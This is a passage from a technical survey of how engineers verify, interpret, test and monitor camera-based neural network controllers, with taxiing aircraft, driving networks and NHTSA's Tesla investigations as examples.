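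A network that estimates position perfectly must turn that second change into a 5-metre difference in its estimate, so its gain is at least 5/7.1 = 0.71. The product of the camera's gain and the network's gain is therefore at least 50. But the camera and network together have a gain of exactly 1, because the estimate moves one metre for every metre the aircraft moves. Applying the small-gain theorem to the camera and the network separately would therefore fail to prove the loop stable, even with a flawless sensor, unless the rest of the loop had a gain below 0.02. In a model where the image jumps whenever an edge crosses a pixel boundary, as in the drone scenes of Habeeb and colleagues, the camera's gain has no upper limit.

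### Lyapunov functions

A single gain also ignores the direction in which the controller pushes, which a Lyapunov function V can take into account. V assigns every state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and this number must decrease at every step. If such a function exists, the loop is asymptotically stable, meaning it stays near the target and eventually returns to it.

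Take the taxiing aircraft near the centre line, with perfect estimates and the approximate two-line law of motion given earlier. Its distance from the centre line is not a Lyapunov function, because an aircraft 5 metres out and pointing 10 degrees outward first rolls further out, to about 5.5 metres. But this function works, with p in metres and θ in degrees:

    V = 0.74 p² + 0.41 pθ + 0.07 θ²

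For that aircraft, V falls from 46 to 27 in one second. From any state, V falls to 0.595 times its value each second, so the aircraft settles on the centre line.

A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. All states with V at most 13.9 lie within 10 metres of the centre line, and since V never rises, an aircraft that starts in this set stays on the runway as long as the approximation holds. The proof is conservative, because the aircraft in the example starts outside this set, at V = 46, yet never goes more than about 5.5 metres from the centre line.

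When a network computes the command, V has to decrease for every command that the network can give. The usual method again replaces each neuron with inequalities and searches for a V that decreases whenever they hold. For some neurons, no accuracy is lost. Detailleur and colleagues describe a ReLU with input z and output y exactly by

    y ≥ 0,   y ≥ z,   y (y - z) = 0

A semidefinite program then searches for a suitable Lyapunov function V. The method provably handles a broad class of networks that includes CNNs. However, in the analysis the controller receives the state, and polynomials describe the plant. Analyzing a CNN connected to a camera would also require a description of the images.

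The search can fail on a stable loop, since deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron. If that neuron is a ReLU and the rest of the loop is linear, the loop only switches between two linear laws, one on each side of a flat boundary. The difficulty must therefore come from the plant and its state variables rather than the size of the network. Programs avoid this difficulty by searching only a limited family of functions, such as polynomials up to a certain degree.

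A second neural network can serve as V, which offers more freedom. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. An automated solver searches for states where V fails to decrease, and training continues with these counterexamples until the solver proves that there are none.

Their guarantee covers only a bounded region, because no algorithm can decide such questions over an unbounded space when they involve functions like the sine. The solver is also too imprecise close to the target, where both V and its decrease approach zero. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a small ball around the target separately and prove stability there with a linear approximation. This controller, too, receives the state instead of an image.

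### Errors that grow away from the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, avoid the camera's enormous gain by treating the camera and the perception network as one sensor. They write its estimate as the true value plus an error e(x), and assume that this error changes only gradually near the training data:

    ‖e(x) - e(x_d)‖ ≤ S ‖x - x_d‖   within a distance r of each training state x_d

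If the error is at most R₀ at the training states, it is at most R₀ + S at a distance of 1 from the nearest one. This amounts to a perception contract that loosens with distance from the data. The estimates are reliable only while the plant stays near the training states, which in turn requires reliable estimates. The study's main theorem resolves this circularity with a small-gain condition.

The plant from the section on perception contracts shows how. With an error in the estimate, it moves according to next x = 0.5x - 0.5e. A single error of 1 shifts x by -0.5, and the effect then fades to -0.25, -0.125 and so on. The sizes add up to 1, so the gain from errors to states is 1, and the theorem requires S × 1 to be below 1. Let the only training state be x = 0, and let the plant start there, with R₀ = 0.5 and S = 0.2. Then

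    |x| ≤ 0.5 / (1 - 0.2) = 0.625

which is the limit that the contract gave. The assumption about the error must hold at least this far from the training state. If r were only 0.5, the plant could drift to where nobody knows how large the errors are.

For this plant, the condition on S cannot be relaxed. If S = 1, the assumption allows e = -x, the error of a network that always estimates zero. The controller then never acts, and x stays where it is. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so a limit on its gain would not exclude it. Dean and colleagues proved that their condition is necessary for a whole class of systems. For other plants, engineers can tolerate a larger S by making the controller less sensitive to errors, but the controller then follows its intended path less closely.

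S has to come from data. Dean and colleagues propose sampling many states around each training state, taking the steepest change in the error and adding a margin. The margin depends on a second smoothness constant, which is also unknown. As with a grid of states, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The main analysis also assumes that the state alone determines the image. The researchers expect many of the results to extend to visual noise if it has only a limited effect on the estimate.

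They tested the approach in the driving simulator CARLA, using 800 by 600 pixel images from a dashboard camera. The network had one convolutional layer with ReLUs and max pooling, followed by a weighted sum, and needed about 30,000 training images to learn one route. The simulated vehicle followed a simple linear law and did not move like a real car. Across 200 runs, controllers designed with the new condition stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, which ignored the growth of the error, drove the vehicle away from the data until the estimates failed. Dean and Recht's follow-up, *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, proved a uniform bound on the error under dense sampling, but for kernel regression, a simpler way of learning than a CNN.

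### Planning around the errors

Dean and colleagues designed their controllers with system level synthesis. In this method, the engineer chooses how strongly each past error may affect the present state (the sequence -0.5, -0.25, -0.125 above is one example), rather than choosing the controller's coefficients directly. For a linear plant, this makes the best controller much easier to compute.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to nonlinear plants. A pretrained image model called DINO and a learned projection reduce each image to a short list of numbers. A simple function of the state predicts these numbers, and the limit on the prediction error depends on the state. The program then optimizes a planned path and the feedback around it together, so that the plant respects every constraint for any permitted combination of errors.

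Because the limit varies with the state, the controller can choose a path through places where the camera is more informative. In simulation, Leeman and colleagues controlled a car with four state variables and a drone with ten from images of at least 512 by 512 pixels. They also stabilized a humanoid robot with 59 state variables during a backflip, though they used partial measurements of its state instead of images. Their method only has to analyse the region around one planned path, whereas a grid over 59 variables would be too large to compute. On a real wheeled robot with an onboard camera, the method produced a higher rate of safe runs than the methods they compared it with, and took less time to compute.

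The guarantee assumes a known, smooth law of motion and a fixed limit on every disturbance and measurement error. It holds only until the planned path ends. Leeman and colleagues use data to calibrate the limits on errors in measurements from images. If glare produces a larger error than any in that data, the robot may leave the region the program calculated for it.

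## Does looking inside the network help the analysis?

An error bound or a Lipschitz constant puts a limit on a network's behaviour but doesn't explain what the network responds to in an image. Interpretability research seeks that explanation, which engineers could use to find faults, choose what to model or monitor, or prove a limit on the network's output. So far, the evidence that this helps is good for finding faults, mixed for modelling and monitoring, and thin for proofs.

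A full explanation may be out of reach. Bojarski and colleagues compare a large network to a set of learned rules too complex for people to understand. Researchers therefore usually ask narrower questions, such as which parts of an image affect the steering.

### Which pixels steer PilotNet

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, present a way to highlight the parts of a road image that contribute most to PilotNet's steering. Researchers call such a picture a saliency map. Each convolutional layer produces several grids of numbers, and the program averages them into one grid per layer. It enlarges the last layer's averaged grid to the size of the one below and multiplies the two, position by position. It repeats this step until it reaches the camera image. For a row of four positions, one step could look like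 this:

    averaged grid of one layer          0 2 4 0
    enlarged grid of the layer above    1 1 0 0
    product                             0 2 0 0

The 4 disappears because the layer above is inactive there.

The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of other cars, but not the nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing. On a street without markings, they highlighted parked cars, and on another road, they highlighted the grass at the edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the team knew, the training data contained no such vehicle.

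To check that these regions control the steering, the team split each image into the highlighted regions and the background, then moved one sideways while the other stayed in place. They first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, a figure they found by trial. It matches the reach of the last convolutional layer, where each value depends on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels. Across 200 images, the median change in steering grew in proportion to the shift of the highlighted regions and was nearly as large as when the whole image moved. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

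This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together dominate the steering in typical images. It does not separate the effect of a lane marking from that of the strip of road around it, because the widened region includes both. A median would also barely change if the background had a large effect in only a few images.

### Maps that barely depend on the weights

The map alone would be weaker evidence than the experiment, because it is calculated using only PilotNet's convolutional layers, not the three dense layers that turn their output into a steering command. Replacing all the weights in the dense layers with random numbers would make the car steer erratically but leave the map unchanged.

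Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for this kind of problem in networks that classify images. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even when the weights were random. The maps did change for GradCAM and for a simpler method that shows how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible although the signs of the values no longer matched the original map.

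In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which needs no training, produces similar pictures. A map that traces the edge of a road may therefore look convincing whatever the network has learned.

They did not test PilotNet's method. *VisualBackProp* (2016), which describes that method in more detail, shows maps from a steering network at six points in its training. The maps gradually concentrate on lane markings, so they do depend on the convolutional weights. The paper acknowledges that there is no standard measure of a map's quality.

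*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized these tests, finding that their results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the paper's own tests, which used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The correct map was therefore known in advance, which is not the case for road images.

Changing the image and measuring the output avoids part of this problem. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a steering network with an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each part of the image. They grouped the heavily weighted parts into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On two of their three sets of driving video, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs made no real difference. Anyone who had read the attention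 map as an explanation would have been wrong about most of it. (The blacked-out images are also unlike anything in the training data, so the test is not perfect.)

Even a correct map shows only where the important pixels are. The PilotNet networks that failed in 2019 steered by the tilt of lampposts in the simulator's images, but a map that highlights a lamppost doesn't show whether the network uses the lamppost's position or its tilt.

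### Cues that accompany the right action

A network trained to imitate a driver can come to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network may learn to brake whenever the light is on.

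Such a network can score very well on recorded driving. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes 20 images a second. The light is off in the first of the 60 images and on in the other 59, so the rule "brake if the light is on" gives the right command for those 59. In a closed loop, where the network controls the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the car never starts to brake.

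The same study describes an experiment by another team in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received the car's past positions as well as the current view, and an otherwise identical one received only the view. The network with more information predicted recorded actions better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did. It also had about twice as many interventions and collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

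A saliency map could suggest that a network relies on the dashboard light, and covering the dashboard would confirm it. De Haan and his co-authors automate this second step. They train one network with a switch for each factor in the input, so it can act with any combination of factors hidden. They then either let it drive with different combinations or ask an expert what to do in the situations where its actions differ most between combinations. They keep the combination that works best.

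Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead start the system in chosen states to find out which factors the expert ignores. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a factor that the expert uses. Both methods need the factors as separate variables, such as speed or the state of a light. A camera supplies pixels, so the factors must first be extracted by another network, which can make mistakes.

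Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier paper attributes them to feedback taking the system into unfamiliar states, not to confusion about causes. Under either explanation, a network that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action. According to the 2026 paper, researchers have found fixes for individual cases, but none has been shown to work for another case, and the general remedy of repeatedly consulting an expert is expensive.

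### Nineteen control neurons

Another approach is to make the part of the network that chooses the action small enough to study neuron by neuron. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents a lane-keeping system in which convolutional layers reduce the camera image to 32 features, and 19 neurons turn these into a steering command. Twelve of the neurons are interneurons, six are command neurons and one is a motor neuron. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) describes a later version in which the 19 neurons have 444 connections and 1,833 parameters.

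Synced (2020), a technology news site, reports that the small network's prediction errors were comparable to those of larger networks, although the whole system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network in the comparison. The 2024 paper adds that the 19-neuron design was more robust than an end-to-end convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network with 64 neurons.

Hasani claimed in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the system focuses on the kerb and the horizon, and that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) illustrates such roles by using decision trees to relate a neuron's activity to the car's heading error and its distance from the middle of the lane. One neuron in a network of this type provides finer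 control when the car is right of the middle.

The convolutional layers remain just as opaque. An engineer can trace a steering command back through the 19 neurons to the 32 features, but the network learned those features during training, and some may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. If a shadow changes a feature in the same way as a lane marking, the 19 neurons will respond identically to both.

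The 19 neurons are also harder to verify than one might expect for so few, because each carries a value over from one image to the next and so adds a state variable to the closed loop. Adding 19 to the taxiing aircraft's two would make 21, far too many for an analysis that divides the states into a grid. The taxi network's 32 ReLUs carry nothing over, so they add no state variables.

### Rules inside the taxiing network

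Engineers can also leave the network as it is and search its neurons for rules. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that records the values of a layer's neurons for many images and whether some condition holds for each image. The tool then builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about those values. Every path through the tree that leads only to images of one kind becomes a rule.

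Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, applied the tool to Boeing's taxiing network, using 13,885 images. They found 396 rules for accurate estimates and 418 for inaccurate ones. One of them reads:

    if neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 of the first dense layer are off,
    then the position estimate is within 1 metre of the true position

One rule involving five neurons applies to 1,792 of the images, or about 13 per cent. The researchers highlighted the pixels that affect these neurons and found that they covered the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which the domain experts expected the network to use to estimate position. For one rule about inaccurate estimates, the highlighted pixels included a blue line on the ground that had probably interfered with the estimate.

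Other rules detect features that people can name. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results of an earlier study of the taxiing network. That study used 450 images labelled by hand. Precision is the share of images matching a rule that have the feature. Recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule.

| Feature | Neurons in the rule | Precision | Recall |
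|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line visible | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line not visible | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94% | 44% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 14% | 46% |
| Heading towards the line | 7 | 74% | 17% |

High precision means little if the feature is common. If 90 per cent of the images showed a centre line, a rule that always answered "visible" would be 90 per cent precise. The rule for detecting a missing line would be more useful as a warning, because the network has little to steer by without the line. That rule was right every time it applied, but it missed 88 per cent of the images without a line.

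The rules helped the team discover that the network made larger errors in images with shadows or dark skid marks, so the engineers knew which images to add to the training data. The team had already learned from labelling the images, without looking inside the network, that all of them showed cloudy daytime weather.

Formica and his co-authors could not repeat the study because the network belongs to Boeing, so they rebuilt the method and tested it on handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma. Precision averaged more than 99 per cent in both cases, but recall was 60 per cent for the digits and 46 per cent for the lymphoma images. These tests were probably easier than the original, because most of the features were classes the networks had learned to recognize, or groups of those classes, whereas nobody had trained the taxiing network to recognize shadows.

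A rule also shows only that activity in some neurons coincides with a feature. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) warns that links between human concepts and a network's output are typically correlations, so an explanation can look right and still mislead. It proposes training the network so that each concept has its own measurable effect on the output.

### Using the rules to monitor

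The run-time guard for the taxiing network consists of such rules, and it roughly halved the modelled probability of failure over three steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues also published counts of the errors it caught and missed. In 152 images, the network placed the aircraft near the centre line when it was far to the left. The guard rejected 48 of these and let 104 through. It did better on heading, rejecting 135 of the 211 images in which the aircraft pointed right but the network estimated left.

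Rules may become less reliable in larger networks. Gopinath and her co-authors tried their tool on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They had 263,168 neuron values for each of 497 images, which makes it easy to find a rule that fits by coincidence. One rule for wrong answers was perfect on the images used to find it, but only 36 per cent precise on new ones.

Saliency maps can also serve as warnings of error. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trains a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its saliency maps. For such a monitor, the maps need to differ between good and bad steering estimates, but people don't need to be able to interpret them.

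Ordinary knowledge of the task can be enough to choose what to model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the taxiing images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate table of error probabilities for each. The analysis can then cover a run in which the light changes halfway through, and it needs no information about the network's neurons.

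### Using the rules to prove something

A rule about a middle layer can divide a proof into two smaller ones. To prove that every input in a set A leads to an output in a set B, it is enough to show that

    every input in A satisfies the rule, and
    every input that satisfies the rule gives an output in B

The first proof involves only the layers before the rule and the second only the remaining computation.

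For Boeing's taxiing network, Kadron and colleagues could check their rules only on 2,777 further images, because their verification tool could not handle the network's convolutions and activation functions. They did obtain proofs for a much smaller taxi network with 32 ReLUs. They took sequences of at least five consecutive images that matched the same rule and recorded the range of each pixel over each sequence. They then tried to prove that the position estimate stays within 10 metres of the centre line for every image that falls within those ranges and matches the rule, and succeeded for 33 of 111 sequences. They obtained no proofs for random sequences that did not share a rule, so the rules helped them choose sets that the tool could handle.

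These proofs bound the network's estimate but not its error. A network could estimate 1 metre when the aircraft is 9 metres from the centre line and still satisfy the proven property. The researchers would have preferred to prove that the estimates are accurate, but they had no formula for the aircraft's true position in every image within the ranges.

Gopinath and colleagues report proofs for a small convolutional network that recognizes digits. They proved one rule in 15 seconds, but it concerns the last ten numbers the network computes, one for each digit, so hardly any computation remains between the rule and the answer. For a rule about the 32 neurons one layer earlier, the proof tool ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three.

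Some research uses proofs to produce explanations. *VeriX* (2022) uses a verification tool to find a set of pixels that is sufficient for an output. If these pixels keep their values, no small change to the others can alter the output by more than a chosen amount. The paper applies this method to a taxiing network that has no convolutional layers and takes grey images of 27 by 54 pixels. Such an explanation is guaranteed to be correct but, like the local robustness proofs it relies on, it covers only small changes to one image.

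### Turning a controller into a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the controller with a decision tree. They train the tree to imitate the network, a process called distillation, and then verify the tree. If the tree branches on the state, each path leads to a box of states that all receive the same fixed command, so an analyst can calculate directly where the plant goes from there.

The aircraft's steering law shows how small such a tree can be. Suppose position ranges over 20 metres and heading over 60 degrees. Dividing these ranges into 15 and 27 parts gives 405 boxes, and one fixed steering angle per box stays within 1 degree of the formula. A balanced tree finds the right box with nine comparisons. But the proof applies to the real controller only if the tree does the steering. If the network keeps steering, we still have to bound the difference between its output and the tree's.

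With images, the tree has to test pixels. A test such as "is pixel 57 brighter than 0.6?" may detect the centre line in one image, but if the aircraft moves slightly, the line falls on a different pixel. The tree needs separate branches for each line position, light level and skid mark.

A ReLU network can be written exactly as a decision tree that branches on whether each ReLU is active. Every path through the tree ends in a weighted sum of the pixels. These paths are the same cases that an exact verification tool may have to check, so converting the network into the tree saves no work.

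Distillation can avoid processing pixels by giving the imitation the true state instead, as Geng and colleagues did with the small networks they trained. Replacing those networks with trees might make the reachable sets faster to compute, but engineers would still need sample runs to measure how far the original controller deviates from the imitation.

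## What do testing and recorded failures show?

Most of the proofs described so far simplify part of the loop, for example by replacing the camera with a surrogate or the network with an error bound. A test can run the complete loop, with a network of any size and as much visual detail as a simulator can render. But simulations and field tests provide no guarantees, as Mitra and colleagues point out.

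Falsification is a directed search for a run that breaks the safety constraint. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to doing so. If the aircraft has to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, the score can be

    margin = 1.5 - largest distance from the centre line during the run

A run that strays by at most 0.9 metres has a margin of 0.6, and one that strays by 4 metres has a margin of -2.5. A search program varies the starting position, the weather or the time of day and looks for lower margins. If the margin is 0.6 at ten in the morning and 0.2 at nine, the program might try eight next.

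A negative margin proves the simulated loop is unsafe, and anyone can check this by repeating the run. If the search finds no negative margin, the loop may be safe or the search may have missed a failure. Simulation is still a useful first stage of a proof because it identifies the cells that cannot be proved safe, as in the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues.

### Four thousand taxi runs

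*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches for failures and helps engineers analyse them. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how the Berkeley team used it on TaxiNet. Boeing had not told the team which images it had trained the network on, so they did not know in advance where the network might be weak.

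The tests varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each test lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first ten seconds, then stay within that distance.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The team then plotted the margin against each condition and found that the network did badly in dim early-morning light and at an intersection about 1,450 metres along the runway, where the usual markings are obscured.

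The network also did badly on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The team also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

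The team retrained the network on new sets of images, each as large as the original set:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement in the second column came from training on a wider range of conditions, before any training focused on known failures. The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

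Adding failure images to an existing training set was less successful. The team took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with 20 per cent more images. It met the requirement in 85 per cent of runs when the extra images were also random, 82 per cent when they came from conditions where a search had found many failures, and 73 per cent when they showed the intersection. The team considers even a 14 per cent failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is only a prototype.

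### Small errors that add up

Many studies have found that small, deliberate changes to an image can cause large errors in a network's output. For a controller, it also matters whether these errors can accumulate over many images. Julian and colleagues investigated this with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to search for a system's most likely failure.

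The aircraft taxi controller receives one image a second, and it fails if the aircraft gets more than 10 metres from the centre line. At each step, a verification tool calculates the small image disturbance that changes the steering most in a given direction. The search for failures therefore chooses only a direction and a strength, instead of 128 separate pixel values. One version of the search builds a tree of possible choices and explores the promising branches more often. Another trains a second network to predict which choices lead to failure.

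When no pixel could change by more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centre line. With a limit of 0.028, or about 7 of the 255 brightness levels, the search found a sequence of 26 disturbances that took the aircraft off the taxiway. It found none at 0.027, but this does not prove that none exists, because even with two choices per image, a run of 40 images allows about a trillion sequences.

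At a strength of 0.035, the search steered the aircraft right and then sharply back to the left, because always pushing it left was not enough to cause a failure. When the search could choose from more strengths, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centre line until it left the taxiway. Random disturbances of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre line, even though the program tried 5,000 at each step and used the most harmful one.

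Skid marks and puddles are unlikely to produce such a well-coordinated sequence. The search ranks failures by likelihood, but it assumes that small disturbances are more common than large ones rather than using measurements from real taxiways. Its most useful result is that when Julian and colleagues restarted the aircraft from other points, it reached the edge only if it crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes. They did not retrain the network to fix this weakness, but they suggest studying whether a second camera on the left wing would help.

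### Working back from the runway's edge

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found failures without simulating a complete run from every starting state. They divided the aircraft's position, heading and distance along the runway into a grid of about a million states, generated one simulator image for each state, and recorded the network's command. A program then worked backwards from the runway's edge to find the smallest safety margin after each state. The worst-case analysis by Lin and colleagues uses the same method, but calculates the next state from the most harmful error instead of the network's actual command. If the smallest margin is zero or negative, the aircraft will leave the runway, and the images along its path are the ones that lead to the failure.

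The calculation took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state would have taken 67.5 days, because the simulator would have to draw new images throughout each run. The result is approximate, since the network may behave differently between grid points, but a simulation can confirm any failure the calculation predicts.

One group of failures began about 110 metres along the runway. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to cause this error. Elsewhere, darkness hid the real centre line and caused failures that did not occur in the morning. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find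 one failure caused by the side marking.

Katz and colleagues described this network and proved that it keeps the aircraft on the runway from many states if a learned generator supplies the images. The simulator's images show details, such as this marking, that a generator may not reproduce. The new failures do not necessarily contradict the proof, because they may start in states that it left undecided.

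The same method revealed different problems in an indoor robot. The robot drove into one particular wall, apparently because the network mistook it for open space. When the researchers changed the wall's colour to match another wall, the network's path followed the floor instead. The network also failed to respond to a glass door through which the floor beyond was visible.

A large error in the network's estimate does not always lead to a failure. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) compared the states in which the taxi network made large errors with those from which the aircraft left the runway. From one state with a large error, the aircraft stayed on the runway, probably because the steering corrected the error's effects later in the run. From another state, the aircraft left the runway even though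 the initial error was small. Changing the threshold for a "large" error did not remove the mismatch. Looking only for large errors would therefore have raised a false alarm in the first case and missed the failure in the second.

The researchers also retrained the network with images from the failing states, which reduced the failing set by 20 per cent. On a runway where none of the added images came from, the average estimation error fell by 10 per cent. But the retrained network did worse than the original from some states there, and it still failed where another runway joined from the right.

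### What failure-free runs can establish

If a search finds no failures, the number of runs says little about the failure rate, because the search did not choose them at random. Random runs do allow a statistical bound. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 - p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

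    (1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. The 400 successful runs of Julian and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.75 per cent. That would not rule out a failure as common as the one caused by the side marking, because a failure that occurs once in 145 runs on average has a 6 per cent chance of not appearing in 400 runs.

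To show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours. Any change to the network during that time would make the earlier hours weaker evidence, because they would have been driven with a different system.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. The Berkeley team sampled times of day and starting positions evenly from fixed ranges, so their 9.1 per cent figure is not the rate at which aircraft would leave a runway in ordinary use.

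Engineers can reduce testing by combining several detectors. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) analyses obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. It divides the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them, then uses statistical tests based on these classes to estimate the probability of a remaining dangerous error and the level of confidence in that estimate.

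The design by Peleska and colleagues has three detection modules, each with two channels. The system accepts a result only if all three modules agree, and otherwise the train falls back to a safe state. The researchers calculate a hazard rate below one per ten million hours, even if all the detectors use cameras. This rate applies only to trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

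The calculation assumes that the modules fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of three modules misses one obstacle in a thousand, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. Engineers could support the figure of one in a thousand with 3,000 successful tests per module. But if fog blinds all three cameras in one case out of 100,000, the combined system fails at least that often, however well each module performs in clear weather. The researchers suggest adding radar, lidar or infrared sensors, which would make such shared failures less likely.

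### From simulation to the track

A failure in simulation does not prove that a real vehicle would fail. In the talk *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) describes how his team compared simulated results with a real car's behaviour. They simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road. The car broke the safety requirement in about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulations. The team then chose seven cases, some safe and some unsafe, and repeated them with a real car on a test track.

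In the track tests mentioned earlier, the real car matched the simulation more often in safe runs than in unsafe ones, though with only seven cases the comparison is rough. The tests did reveal a cause, since the car's perception software had lost track of the pedestrian several times. Simulation had therefore led the team to a real weakness, although it did not predict every outcome.

### Two investigations of Tesla cars

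A camera-based car can brake when the road is clear or fail to brake for an obstacle. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated Tesla cars for both kinds of failure.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) concerns sudden braking with no vehicle ahead. The agency counted reports about roughly 25,900 of 695,000 cars. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the agency identified no collisions. It closed the investigation in June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard and a sharp fall in reports, but did not rule out a safety defect.

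Some of the data matched Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests, but does not prove, that the loss of radar contributed. Complaints also rose around the time of a recall and news coverage, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

The other investigation covers crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it began in October 2024 and concerns Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras to monitor the road. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognize that visibility was poor for its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. The agency found further crashes in similar conditions in which the system lost track of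 a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically comes before a recall. By early December 2026, there was no sign of an outcome. Tesla's own analysis suggests that an update to the system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

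Neither investigation shows that a convolutional network caused the failures. Glare may have removed the vehicle ahead from the image, the network may have missed a visible vehicle, or later software may have discarded a correct detection. The published summaries do not show which of these happened. The Berkeley team could separate such causes by repeating a failed run with perfect estimates, but investigators cannot repeat a real crash and depend on the manufacturer's records. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* also covers Tesla's design strategies and testing, which could reveal more about the cause.

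## How are safety limits enforced without a full proof?

No proof or test can yet rule out every failure of a large network that controls a machine from images. Engineers can still add components that check the machine while it runs and intervene before it reaches an unsafe state. These components are often simple enough to verify even if the network is not. But they require information about the machine's position, which often comes from the same camera the network uses.

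### Handing control to a simpler controller

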